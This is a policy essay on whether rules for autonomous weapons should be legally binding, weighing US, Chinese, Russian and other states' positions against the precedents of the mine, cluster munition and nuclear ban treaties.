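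In November 2026 the American and Chinese presidents talked about AI in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) notes that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) quotes the Chinese account, according to which the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

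These remarks are welcome but very vague. The officer who launches a munition over the valley road is "involved" in the decision, so Bessent's phrase would permit every autonomous weapon described so far. Diplomats could test whether the two governments meant more than that by asking them to put the same sentence into the expert group's text in 2027.

### Should the rules be binding?

In its working paper for the Review Conference, the United States argued that a non-binding text would be the best outcome because states could apply it at once, without waiting for ratification, and revise it as technology and military practice changed. It added that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use them properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. In 2023 American officials had feared that a treaty would hold back useful technology in the countries that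 obeyed it.

Speed is a weak argument for choosing a non-binding text. The United States wanted until the end of 2029 to produce a first version of its own. Canada and its partners brought the treaty banning anti-personnel mines into force less than two and a half years after inviting states to conclude it.

The argument about revision is stronger. The first mines protocol dates from 1980, and the parties did not adopt a stronger version until 1996. States that had accepted the old version could decline the new one. Autonomous weapons will change faster than mines did, so a treaty that specified sensors or test methods in its main text could soon be out of date.

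Drafters can avoid this by making the main duties binding and leaving the technical advice voluntary. Norway and Switzerland said in September that they were open to such a mixture, though both want a binding core. One model is the Convention's 2003 protocol on unexploded munitions, which combines legal duties with an annex of voluntary best practices. The United States, Russia, China and India have all accepted that protocol.

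A voluntary text also depends on whichever government is in office. The United States wrote its 2023 declaration and endorsed the Seoul text in 2024, but by 2026 it was staying away from meetings on the same subject. A treaty would not have guaranteed better conduct, since a government can refuse to ratify or can withdraw, but the government would at least have to do so openly. A party that leaves the Convention must give a year's notice, and if it is at war when the year ends, it remains bound until the war ends.

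Russia mainly argues that existing law is enough. In September it told delegates that autonomous weapons have "big advantages" and can significantly reduce harm in war. Hiebert quotes a Russian diplomat who said more bluntly in May 2023 that many delegations' priority was human control, but "for the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different."

The American position undermines the claim that existing law is enough. In 2024 the United States also said that humanitarian law already provides the framework of prohibitions and regulations. Yet in September 2026 its delegate said the group "simply needs more time" on issues including how the existing rules apply to these weapons. If governments still cannot agree on that after more than ten years, an officer can hardly be expected to work it out before a launch. Governments could clarify the law without a treaty, but a non-binding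 clarification would leave each army free to keep its own interpretation.

China, India and Israel are harder to place than Russia:

- **China** supported a legally binding protocol in 2016, on the model of the one on blinding lasers. In 2018 it called for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, under its own very narrow definition. Hiebert describes its support for a ban as on and off, and in September 2026 it asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept.
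- **India** wants more time for discussion, including on how states apply the agreed elements at home. It opposes parallel sets of rules in other forums, and any text that stigmatises the technology or impedes legitimate research.
- **Israel** says the September report does not prejudge what its elements will become. It is ready to keep talking within the Convention, but Farge lists it among the opponents of binding rules.

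All three prefer the Convention, where each has a veto. Their preference may still be sincere, because many governments that want a treaty share it. South Africa, which asked for a negotiating mandate, warned that moving the talks elsewhere would deepen divisions. South Korea gave a similar warning about splitting the effort between forums.

New Zealand made the most practical case for binding rules. Its delegate said a treaty would be durable, set common standards and strengthen compliance. Brazil prefers the Convention but will not wait for it indefinitely. Stop Killer Robots considers the choice of forum less important than starting negotiations.

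### A treaty without the major military powers

In September, Singapore's delegate stated the main objection to a binding instrument. Many people see such an instrument as the gold standard, the delegate said, but one that the states with the most advanced weapons did not join would "hardly be considered effective".

The earlier bans give mixed evidence. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, so the treaty clearly changed what its members do. It also influenced the United States, which never joined, but that influence did not last through changes of government or a major war. In 2014 President Obama ruled out using anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula. President Trump lifted that restriction in 2020 and President Biden restored it in 2022, but in 2024 the Biden administration sent mines to Ukraine.

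Russia, also outside the mine ban treaty, has used mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. Both sides in that war have fired cluster munitions, and the United States supplied some of Ukraine's. The nuclear ban has had even less effect on states outside it, since none of the nine nuclear-armed states has given up its weapons.

Members can also leave. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice under the Mine Ban Treaty in 2025 and had all left by the end of February 2026. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it would stop applying the treaty, although a withdrawal during a war takes effect only once the war ends. All six border Russia, their most dangerous neighbour, which never joined the treaty, and they abandoned the ban when they thought they might need anti-personnel mines.

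A treaty among willing states would probably hold best where obeying it brings little disadvantage in battle. Members could limit how long their munitions search for targets, keep them out of towns, test them properly and refuse to sell them to armed groups, whatever Russia does. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be more fragile. Countries far from a likely front might observe it for decades, but those on Russia's border might never join.

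A treaty of this kind could influence some states that do not join it, because many of its likely members import weapons. If members could buy only munitions with a fixed time limit, a cap on attacks and documented error rates, a company that wanted their business would have to build in those features, and might find it cheaper to include them for every customer. The effect would be much weaker on the United States, Russia and China, whose armies buy mostly from their own industries.

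The text would also have to deal with alliances. A Norwegian unit might fight beside an American one that uses weapons Norway has renounced. The cluster munitions treaty lets members take part in joint operations with non-members, but they may not use the banned weapons themselves or expressly request their use. Without a similar clause, few NATO members would sign.

A partial treaty is therefore worth having, but a protocol that the major powers accept would be much better. Supporters lose fairly little by working in the Convention until November 2028, provided they also prepare to negotiate elsewhere. During 2027 they could write the clauses a complete treaty needs, find a government willing to host negotiations and ask the 70 parties whether they would support an Article 8 proposal. Blanchard and Goussac found that some diplomats expected a binding instrument to take another decade. Governments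 that want one sooner should agree before the 2028 meeting on the date and place of the first session outside the Convention.
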